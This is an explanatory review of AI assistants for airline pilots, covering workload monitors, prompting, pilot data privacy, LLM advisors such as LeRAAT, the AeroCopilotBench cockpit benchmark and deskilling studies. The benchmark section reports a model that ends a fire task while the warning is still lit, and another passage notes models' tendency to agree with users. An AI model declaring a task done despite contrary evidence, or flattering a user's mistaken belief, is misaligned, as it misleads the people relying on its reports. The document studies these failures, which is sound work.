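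The researchers compared two versions:

| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a task | Pilot must agree first | Happens without confirmation |
| Making a decision | Pilot chooses from several options | Pilot accepts or rejects one recommendation |

Each pilot faced the same four situations with and without the display. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded workload, situation awareness and decisions about tasks. The comparison could show whether asking for consent burdens a busy pilot more than it improves awareness. However, the two versions differ in how they present decisions, so any difference in results might come from the recommendations instead.

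DLR said only that initial results showed the display "can support the work in the cockpit". It gave no figures for either version, and no fuller results seem to have appeared since. *Hierarchical task analysis of current two pilot cockpit operations* (Ebrecht, 2025) breaks down what two pilots do today, as groundwork for sharing tasks with automation. The *DARWIN* page from SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, lists the project's end date as 31 May 2026.

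The project has also flown its "digital co-pilot" in a real aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes several flights with simulated emergencies, and DLR's *DARWIN* states that the trials confirmed lower workload and better situation awareness. This may well be true, but neither announcement supports the claim with measurements, so readers can't tell how large the benefits were or whether some pilots did worse.

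DARWIN's way of estimating workload is promising because it doesn't rely only on measurements of the pilot's body. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* describes a monitor that predicts upcoming workload from the planned route and events such as route changes. The assistant could then propose moving a task before the descent gets busy. The developers acknowledge that the monitor needs to get better at predicting when tasks will occur and how much harder they become when a pilot does several at once, which is when a pilot would most need an accurate estimate.

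A separate DARWIN monitor detects drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation. These are easier to detect than moderate overload because a sleeping pilot looks different from an alert one on camera.

Even less is known about AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's assistant. In a trial, 21 pilots each flew three situations with and without it. During taxiing, it followed their radio conversations with air traffic control and helped them keep track of instructions. It also helped them make decisions in cruise and prepare for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, but DLR (2025) doesn't describe AIR-DA as adapting to their gaze. In November 2025, DLR said it would evaluate the data over the following weeks, and CORDIS also described the evaluation as unfinished. As of October 2026, no results seem to have been published.

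### Prompts that replace checking

Another way to keep pilots attentive is to ask them questions. For her dissertation, *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model*, Taylor (2019) had a small group of airline pilots answer questions about the situation while they flew a simulator. She then interviewed them and concluded that answering questions could reduce complacency and improve situation awareness. The pilots also found the questions helpful when a system failed unexpectedly.

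These conclusions come mainly from what the pilots said afterwards. People who have just answered questions meant to keep them alert may overestimate how well the questions worked, so a stronger test would compare how many failures pilots notice with and without the questions.

One advantage of questions over simple prompts is that they can lead pilots to check what the automation is doing. The airspeed was momentarily correct as the Asiana aircraft passed 500 feet, so "check speed" would have shown the crew nothing wrong. If asked "What is controlling the speed?", they would have looked at the mode label and perhaps discovered that nothing was. But a crew that late in an approach has no time to answer questions, so this one would have been more useful a minute earlier.

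Both kinds of prompt add something for the pilot to attend to, and could lead pilots to wait for a prompt instead of checking on their own. In the earlier example, checking the less reliable system prevented 1 unit of harm on average and took effort equivalent to 0.2 units. If an assistant catches nine of every ten failures in time, the pilot's own check prevents only 0.1 units on average, so it is no longer worth the effort.

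Whether the assistant improves safety then depends on how well the pilot was monitoring before. If pilots stop checking and rely on an assistant that catches 90% of failures, the share caught rises for those who used to catch 50% and falls for those who used to catch 95%. If they keep checking as before, and their misses are unrelated to the assistant's, pilot and assistant together catch 95% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. Prompts are most useful for pilots who monitor badly, and might reduce safety among those who monitor well if they relax.

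The trials give some support to both sides. Pilots in the AdaptiveCoPilot trial made more errors with guidance, and one worried that pilots who got used to a system making decisions might panic if it failed. Pilots in the HARVIS trial made better decisions with prompts, at least over a few simulated approaches. The 1996 experiment did more to avoid the problem, because participants had to do the task themselves and weren't told which gauge to look at.

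A fair test would need to last much longer. Researchers could give half of a group of airline pilots an assistant for several months, then secretly disable it in a simulator and compare how often each half noticed an abnormal speed. None of the trials described here did this. Meanwhile, an airline that wanted to use prompts could limit them to cases like those HARVIS looks for, where a value is already abnormal and the pilot appears to have missed it. Pilots would then hear few prompts on an ordinary flight and have less chance to depend on them.

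### Who sees the data

An assistant that monitors pilots also creates a record of them, and pilots have objected to less intrusive recordings. Accident investigators want video recorders in the cockpit, but the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, has opposed them, partly because it is concerned about privacy and misuse of the images.

Gaze and brain recordings could be more damaging because they seem to show what a person was thinking. If an eye tracker shows that a first officer did not look at the airspeed for 40 seconds, an airline could treat this as evidence of negligence, even if the first officer was dealing with a more urgent problem. Heart recordings could end a pilot's career, because pilots need a medical certificate to work and the recordings might reveal an irregular heartbeat. Since detecting one could also save a life, it is hard to argue that nobody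 should ever look at the data.

The simplest protection is to process the measurements on the aircraft and delete them after the flight. But pilots differ, so an assistant may need data from many flights to learn what is normal for each one. FETA avoids collecting this data by comparing every pilot with the same 16 pilots, which is likely to cause more false alarms. An airline could let pilots keep their own baseline on a personal device and prohibit using it to discipline them. Accident investigators would probably still ask for any data that survived a crash.

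These rules affect both how fair the assistant is and how well it works. Pilots who think their airline will judge them on where they look may glance at the airspeed every few seconds so that the camera records it, whether or not they take in the number.

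## Advisors built on large language models

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. An advisor built on one could help with problems that no cockpit screen was designed for. For example, a pilot could ask how a hydraulic failure affects landing distance, then ask about wet runways. Wen and colleagues used a language model only to choose how to present the next step of a checklist, but other researchers let the model write the advice itself.

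### From a fuel gauge to a sentence

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisor built at Stanford University for an Airbus A320neo in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. A plugin reads data from the simulator, and a relay server gathers the information that OpenAI's GPT-4o needs to write the advice. The plugin then displays the advice in a window.

The advisor normally waits in an "armed" state. If one of the aircraft's main alarms goes off, the advisor becomes "active" and gives advice without being asked. The pilot can ask it questions in its "interactive" state.

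Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. To reduce this risk, LeRAAT uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in the aircraft's manuals and gives them to the model along with the question.

In one test scenario, a pilot flying from Miami to San Francisco notices that the two wing tanks hold uneven amounts of fuel. The middle column below follows this problem through the system. The last column lists errors that the design would allow, though the paper does not report that they happened.

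| Step | What happens | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The pilot notices the imbalance and opens the assistant | The pilot doesn't notice, and no alarm starts the assistant |
| Collect flight data | The plugin sends the flight data and any warning messages | A gauge is wrong, or the data leave out something relevant |
| Search the manuals | Software picks the ten passages closest in meaning to the problem | It finds the procedure for an imbalance but not the one for a leak |
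| Add the surroundings | The server lists nearby runways and their weather | The list includes a closed runway |
| Write the advice | The model combines all of this into a short answer | The model contradicts a passage or fills a gap with a guess |
| Deliver it | The pilot reads the answer, then acts or asks another question | The pilot misses a condition, or the situation has changed |

The search software splits the manuals into short, overlapping passages and converts each into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find those closest to the pilot's problem. But a procedure for correcting a fuel imbalance may use similar words to one for a fuel leak. If the search returns only the imbalance procedure during a leak, the model might quote the manual accurately and still advise opening the crossfeed valve, as the Air Transat crew did in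 2001.

There is some evidence that the search is a weak point. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) asked three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots to rate a similar tool's answers to five questions. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the model, but the main area for improvement was the relevance of the passages the tool retrieved.

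A language model that is given better information still makes some errors in what it writes. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on engine faults. Adding expert knowledge of how the parts fail raised the model's coverage of the relevant chain of causes from 34% to about 71%, but lowered its hallucination rate by only 19.7%.

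### What pilots made of LeRAAT

LeRAAT identified the fuel leak and listed diversion airports in order of priority. Three professional pilots flew this scenario and another in which two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather. In the second scenario, the system advised them to continue and land because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air.

All three pilots valued the advisor's help in choosing where to divert. One, an A320 pilot, said other systems lacked this "synthesis of where you are, where you can go, and for which reasons". The pilots wanted to talk to the advisor instead of typing, and they wanted it to have more information on runway directions and NOTAMs, the official notices of hazards such as closed runways.

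Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed LeRAAT's advice resolved the problems faster, but they rightly did not treat this as proof of success. With only three pilots, the difference could easily come from differences between the pilots themselves. A pilot who accepts a poor diversion without checking it will also finish quickly, and LeRAAT's ranked list of airports encourages the same over-reliance as older recommenders.

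The same laboratory has since run a larger test in a real aircraft. Beach (2026) reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, with and without an iPad assistant that searches the manuals. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing failures. They were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper seems to have appeared by October.

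### Wrong advice about the flaps

A simulator test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave much worse results. *A Pilot Study*, presented by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues in March 2025, compared two assistants in trials with 23 pilots, few of whom were airline pilots. Eleven could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. The others had LISA, which draws on past accident reports and gives short warnings without being asked.

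The pilots had to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded light aircraft on a very hot day. On the first flight, the engine was not producing full power, so the safe choice was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the language model abandoned it, compared with 80% of those with LISA. On the second flight, the engine worked properly, but the pilots needed to choose the safer runway and leave the flaps up. Four of the 11 pilots with the language model climbed to safety, compared with all of those with LISA.

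By then, nine of the 11 had stopped using the model. Its long answers had frustrated many pilots. The two who still used it got bad advice about the flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model wrongly applied this to an aircraft that needed them up.

The bad advice may well have contributed to the crashes of the two pilots who followed it, since it would have reassured a pilot who had doubts. But five of the nine pilots who ignored the model also crashed. If the model had made no difference, there would be about a 38% chance that two pilots picked at random from the 11 were both among the seven who crashed.

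The experiment also can't show that a language model is worse than no assistant, because every pilot had either LISA or the language model. LISA had a large advantage because it could read the simulator's live data. The language model apparently had only information about the aircraft and the airports, its documents and whatever the pilot told it. A pilot who hadn't noticed the weak engine had no reason to ask about it. This is a good argument for connecting an advisor to live data and letting it start by itself, as LeRAAT does when an alarm goes off.

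### An executable cockpit

Tests with pilots are slow and expensive, so researchers also test models without pilots. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) uses 300 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as regulations and airport ground operations. But a model might answer questions about a fire procedure correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can carry out emergency procedures. The model acts as the pilot monitoring in a simulated single-engine Cessna 172S or twin-engine Piper PA-44, reading instruments and setting switches while an imaginary captain flies. Because the model operates the aircraft's systems, as an AI co-pilot would, its scores are only an indirect guide to how well it would advise.

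The researchers built 73 tasks from emergency procedures in the two aircraft's handbooks, covering problems such as engine failures, fires and landing gear that won't extend. A simulated fire goes out only after the model has taken the necessary actions, so the model cannot simply declare it extinguished.

To pass, a model must meet two conditions:

1. It leaves the aircraft in the state the handbook requires, including every switch the researchers listed as a goal.
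2. It breaks none of the task's safety rules at any point. For instance, it must not open the cabin vents during an electrical fire until the fire is out. Closing them again does not cancel the violation.

Each of 12 models attempted every task three times. These are the scores in the version of September 2026:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
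|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% |
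| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

Newer models could beat these scores within months, but the gap between knowing about aviation and performing well in the cockpit may last longer. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered about equally well, but Qwen passed less than half as many cockpit runs as DeepSeek.

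### Steps that come and go

Two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs achieved the essential result, such as shutting down the burning engine, but left some other required item undone. Some of these items may matter little on a particular flight, so a failed run does not necessarily mean a crash.

Models often left out a step that they had carried out in another attempt at the same task. This was true of 22 of the 25 omissions recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol. This inconsistency is a serious weakness in an emergency, when a crew may get only one attempt.

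Pilots have long used printed checklists to deal with the same weakness in themselves. In an advisor, ordinary software could similarly keep the official list of steps and tick each one off, while the language model explains the steps and answers questions.

### Good sense and the wrong aircraft

The other main failure was more systematic. Models replaced the handbook's instruction with something that sounded sensible but was wrong for that aircraft. Yuan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found several of the same mistakes in at least three of them:

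- During an engine fire, the Piper's handbook requires the pilot to open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment. Three models closed it to starve the fire of air.
- When the Cessna's electrical voltage was too high, the handbook required the pilot to turn off one of the two circuits that power the radios and navigation equipment. All four models left it on in some runs because they treated that equipment as essential.

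In one attempt at the electrical fire task, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery armed because this seemed normal, so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the fire warning was still there each time. It wrote that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, restored the power and ended the task.

Stronger models improved less over weaker ones on tasks where these shared mistakes were common. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40% of its runs on those 20 tasks, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that had been about equally difficult for the weakest models.

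The researchers gave the models no handbook text and told them to answer from memory. An advisor like LeRAAT would look up the procedure, which should prevent many of these mistakes but perhaps not all, since the model in the Telluride test had the aircraft's manuals and still gave the usual advice about flaps.

### What happens when a pilot follows the advice

AeroCopilotBench involves no pilots, so it doesn't measure how a model's advice would affect one. A pilot who follows the model instead of the handbook will repeat all of the model's mistakes. Using the handbook with the model as a second check could work better than either alone, as in the earlier diversion example, if the two make different mistakes and the pilot resolves disagreements well.

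The pilot's mistakes and the model's are probably related. Many pilots learn in aircraft that take off with some flap, and the model's wrong answer at Telluride matched that habit. A model that fills gaps with general knowledge and a pilot new to an aircraft are both most likely to be wrong where that aircraft differs from most others. The model then confirms the pilot's mistake instead of catching it.

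A language model's wrong answers also tend to be as well written as its right ones, so a pilot can't detect an error from the style. Showing the relevant page of the handbook beside the advice would help, and one of the pilots Storath and colleagues interviewed asked for links to original documents. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* describes a simple version in a flight-planning product, launched in July 2026, which summarises NOTAMs in plain language but keeps the original notices. Showing the source makes a misquotation easy to catch, but it is less useful if the advisor has accurately quoted the procedure for a different problem.

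### The time a conversation takes

In Beach's article, Marc Schlichting, who worked on both Stanford tests, said the assistant can return guidance within seconds, while a pilot needs longer to look through checklists and manuals. But the pilot also has to describe the problem, take in the answer and check it. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 100-word answer takes 40 seconds, during which an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute would lose 800 feet.

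Speech leaves a pilot's eyes free for the instruments but competes with the radio and the other pilot. Text is easier to skim or return to, but the pilot has to look away from the instruments to read it. Outside aviation, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) found that people doing industrial tasks reported less mental effort with a chatbot than with a dashboard, but the chatbot saved time only on simpler tasks. Handling an emergency with several failures is unlikely to be a simple task.

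Designers can ask the model for short answers, as Schlichting and colleagues did, but a short answer may omit an important condition. For example, "Open the vents" is quicker to read than "Open the vents once the fire is out", but opening them while the fire is still burning could kill the crew.

### Asking the pilot instead

A language model could also ask questions, and the pilot could answer in ordinary speech instead of choosing from a menu. During the fuel leak, it might ask, "How much fuel should be in the right tank by now?" A pilot who works this out will see that fuel is missing and may think of a leak before the advisor mentions one.

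A language model that asks pilots questions could keep them thinking, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The airline pilots in Taylor's study thought that answering questions had helped them, but those questions didn't come from a language model. AeroCopilotBench instructs models not to ask the captain anything, so its scores don't show which models ask useful questions. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language model questions airline pilots during a flight.

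The model would also need to respond well to the pilot's answers, because language models tend to agree with their users. If a tired pilot wrongly blames a faulty fuel gauge, a model that agrees would make the pilot more confident in the mistake. A safer advisor would ask what else the pilot would expect to see if the gauge were faulty, such as a fuel-flow reading that matches the other engine's.

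Researchers could test this with the Hamburg closure from Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They could randomly assign pilots to receive either a recommendation to divert to Hanover or a question about what could go wrong there from the model, then compare how many in each group think of the traffic. A broad question such as "What else might matter?" could help even if the advisor has no traffic data.

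### What companies have announced

Manufacturers have so far announced more language-model projects for engineers and schedulers than for airline pilots. In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI that covers technical documents and engineering (Airbus, 2026). Airbus said the companies would also explore using models on board aircraft for tasks such as recognising objects, but it did not announce an advisor for pilots. The following month, Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reported that pilot assistance was among the intended uses.

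Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes navigation and flight-planning software, announced its first AI agents for airlines in October 2026. According to AVweb, the agents mainly help with crew schedules and disruptions. No airline seems to have announced that its pilots use a language model for advice during emergencies.

Products may reach private pilots sooner. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes three companies bringing AI to general aviation, which includes most private flying. Schlichting and colleagues expect language models to be most useful there because the pilots usually have less training. But those pilots may be less able to recognise a wrong answer, and many fly without a second pilot who might question it.

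## Whether advice itself erodes skill

An AI advisor leaves the flying and the decisions to the pilot, so it should erode skill less than a machine that takes over the whole task. But it still replaces some of the pilot's thinking. A pilot whose tablet marks every closed runway and strong crosswind no longer has to read each report and work out what matters, and after a year may be slower at doing so if the tablet fails.

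The tests with pilots can't show whether advice itself erodes skill, because most of them lasted a single session. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave each pilot three problems to solve. Nobody seems to have published a study that followed pilots using an advisor for months, although airlines or manufacturers may have unpublished data. Testing pilots repeatedly with the advisor switched on would not answer the question because, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, good performance with an aid does not imply good performance later without it.

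The nearest evidence comes from doctors and programmers, some of whom already work with AI that advises them.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a growth. The doctor still handles the camera and decides what to remove, so the software is an advisor.

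In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

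Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over those months could explain some or all of the fall:

- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.
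- The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that age and sex don't capture.
- The centre with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, which could partly be an unusually good spell coming to an end. But that doesn't easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

Another result suggests that AI exposure does not fully explain the drop in unaided detection. In the three months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it before then. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, we would expect them to do at least as well with the software as they had before it arrived. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the software. But the difference could be due to chance, and doctors who look only where the software points might do worse even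 with its help.

In a letter replying to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel, and that the shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not provide definitive conclusions.

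### Two more reassuring studies

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Two other studies of colonoscopy found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

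| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower afterwards, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The estimated drop in Poland was 31%. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss that large, but it is consistent with a smaller one.

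The study may also understate the effect of relying on AI. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were well over a year further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that the doctors who started out best kept improving. However, the data came from one centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

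*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, is less reassuring. It reports that doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and suggests that the software may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The red marks on slightly wet runways in the Hamburg problem may have had a similar effect on pilots. A study that counted only how many things pilots notice could miss a shift in attention from important facts to trivial ones.

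### Lost skill or lost habit

The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They probably had not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they may have stopped searching as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

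Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian studies might have found different results because of their different designs. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The effect on unaided work may therefore fade once people stop expecting help. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for the problem, which would be closer to automation complacency that carries over to days when the automation is off.

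The distinction affects how an airline should respond. Reminding pilots that the advisor is off may be enough if they have only stopped looking, but if they have forgotten how to judge a weather report, a reminder won't help and they need training.

### Learning with an assistant

A new first officer who has always had an advisor might never acquire some skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a similar problem by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write all of the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

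The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster on the tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

The researchers watched screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking about the problem, for instance by asking only conceptual questions or requesting explanations along with the code. Average quiz scores for these three ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%.

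The evidence that the manner of use matters most is weaker than it looks because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes, participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious people may both ask for explanations and do well on quizzes. Each pattern also had only about four people on average. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants knew that a quiz would follow, so people in an ordinary job might make even less effort to learn.

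Other experiments suggest the same, but they are not conclusive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one in which access to an assistant raised people's scores on a later test taken without AI, mainly among those who had used it to explain concepts. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance harmed people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

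Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers control how the assistant behaves. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) summarises one in which students practised with GPT-4. Students who used an unrestricted version later scored 17% lower on exams without it, while those whose version gave hints but no direct answers showed no such decline.

### What carries over to pilots

Much like pilots with an AI advisor, the colonoscopy doctors were experienced professionals who did the physical work themselves while software showed them where to look.

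But doctors look for adenomas in every colonoscopy, while a pilot may go years without diverting a flight. At least two of the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had never diverted. The comparison with colonoscopy therefore fits an advisor used to interpret the weather on every flight better than one used only in emergencies.

The programming result applies best to pilots who are still learning. A captain with 10,000 hours already knows what makes an airport unsuitable, but a first officer who has seen only marked tables may not. The experiment measured what people remembered right after a short task, so it provides little evidence of how fast an established skill fades.

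None of this evidence concerns steering an aircraft. An advisor doesn't touch the controls, so there is little reason to expect it to harm that part of manual skill. A pilot who comes to rely on prompts is more likely to lose skill at scanning the instruments than at steering.

### How a better checker can weaken the reserve

Even if advice has no direct effect on skill, it can change how much practice an organisation is willing to pay for. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this. In the model, an organisation has people and an automated checker looking for errors. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training:

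next period's skill = the skill that survives + what practice and training add

The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence available. With their settings, it works out as

chance of detection = Φ(√(0.25 + S + C) − 1.645)

Here 0.25 is the evidence people have without special training, S is what their skill adds and C is what the checker adds. Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability, and 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

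Suppose S is 0.48. With a weak checker (C = 2.25), one more unit of skill raises detection from about 53% to 64%. With a strong one (C = 16), it raises detection by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the checker already catches nearly everything. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore invest less in skill when it has the better checker. In the model, this can happen even if the organisation knows that skill fades and nobody is complacent.

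Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers:

| Checker | What it adds (C) | Skill kept (S) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with invented settings, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. They illustrate how people could catch only 21.5% of errors on the day that a system that had been catching 99.3% stops working.

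The strongest checker is still the best of the three on average. Over a long run that includes the failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it is to miss errors during a failure. In the model, the organisation with the strongest checker could keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure, at about 15% above its minimum cost.

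Retraining people after a failure takes time, so it can't replace skill they already have. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that people lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training starts to help four periods after the failure. The 10%, like the other settings, is hypothetical. If the job needs a skill level of 1, people who start at 1 will have dropped to 0.9³ = 0.729 by the fourth decision. To meet the requirement at all four decisions, they have to start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372, about 37% above the minimum. An airline could face a similar wait if it had to switch off a faulty advisor three months before its pilots' next simulator sessions.

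Realistic settings for pilots would be hard to find. *The enrichment paradox* sets pilots' forgetting rate at 0.002 per month, based on work by Casner and Schooler. But they tested pilots in single simulator sessions, which can't show how fast anyone forgets.

The model also leaves out things that matter in a cockpit. It assumes that people know when the checker has failed, but an advisor may keep giving confident but wrong advice. It also lets an organisation delay a decision until help arrives, which a crew low on fuel can't do. Nor does it include the legal minimums for practice that airlines have to meet, though these cover take-offs and landings and wouldn't stop an airline from cutting practice at planning diversions.

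### Designs meant to preserve skill

Designers could try to keep the benefits of an advisor while leaving the pilot enough to practise.

| Design | Nearest test | Did the test measure later skill? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot commits to a plan before seeing advice | Online participants and veterinary radiologists | No, it measured decisions made with advice |
| The advisor is off on some flights | People in a laboratory who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes | Partly, it measured monitoring later in the same experiment |
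| The system coaches the pilot after landing | No test with pilots in the sources cited here | No |
| The advisor gives hints instead of answers | Students practising with GPT-4 | Yes, in exams without AI |

Committing to a plan before seeing the AI's advice gives pilots practice at planning on every flight, but only if they take it seriously. After a hundred uneventful flights, a pilot may name the usual alternate airport without thinking, just to see the advice.

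Switching the advisor off lets pilots practise the whole task, including gathering the information. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for doctors, along with separate records of their performance with and without AI. In the Polish study, however, doctors worked without AI on nearly half of their colonoscopies, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice might work better if someone tells the pilot afterwards what they missed.

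Withholding advice on a flight with passengers also carries a risk. An airline could reduce it by keeping the advisor running silently and letting it interrupt only for something dangerous, such as fuel falling below the legal reserve. Pilots might then take silence as a sign that nothing is dangerously wrong, but they would still do the ordinary planning themselves.

Coaching after landing avoids that problem, because the pilot has no advisor to lean on during the flight. Sellen and Horvitz suggest designing AI as a coach that builds skills people keep when they aren't using it, but they did not test this. After a flight on which the destination nearly closed, for example, the system could show the crew that they had never checked how many other aircraft would need the same alternate airport. But this advice comes too late to improve the decision. The system would also have to identify what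 a good decision would have been, which is often unclear when the flight ended safely.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a related idea to racing drivers. The software shares control of the car and takes into account what the student could learn, as well as safety and speed. A student who drives well on the ideal line may struggle to recover after drifting wide, so the software gives weight to practicing recovery. The software is an AI co-pilot rather than an advisor, but an advisor could use the same principle and step back from the tasks a particular pilot most needs to practice.

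### A year with different advisors

An airline could find out whether advice erodes skill by giving different advisors to different pilots for a year and then testing all the pilots without an advisor. One group might have a ranked recommendation, another continuous support, and a third a plain table of airports with no marks or advice. The third group is essential because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, if using AI weakens people's unaided work, comparing days with AI to days without it will make the AI look better than it is.

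Giving the advisor to individual pilots at random would be awkward, because two pilots share a cockpit and would see each other's advice. The airline could instead randomize by crew base, the airport where a pilot usually starts work. Gan and Gan suggest giving a tool to teams in a random order until everyone has it. Airlines might prefer this approach, but the comparison would have to end before the last base received its advisor.

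All the pilots would fly a simulator test before the year began and another at the end, with examiners who didn't know which advisor each pilot had used. The test would need separate parts:

1. For manual skill, the pilot flies an approach by hand on basic instruments. The simulator records the average distance from the correct path and speed, since a pass mark would hide small losses.
2. For cognitive flying skill, the pilot replans the flight after an airport closes. Examiners count which relevant facts the pilot looks for, including one that none of the advisors covered.
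3. For detection of failures, the researchers plant a slow altimeter or a fuel leak without warning and time how long the pilot takes to notice it.
4. The researchers then tell the pilot that something is wrong and plant another fault of similar difficulty.

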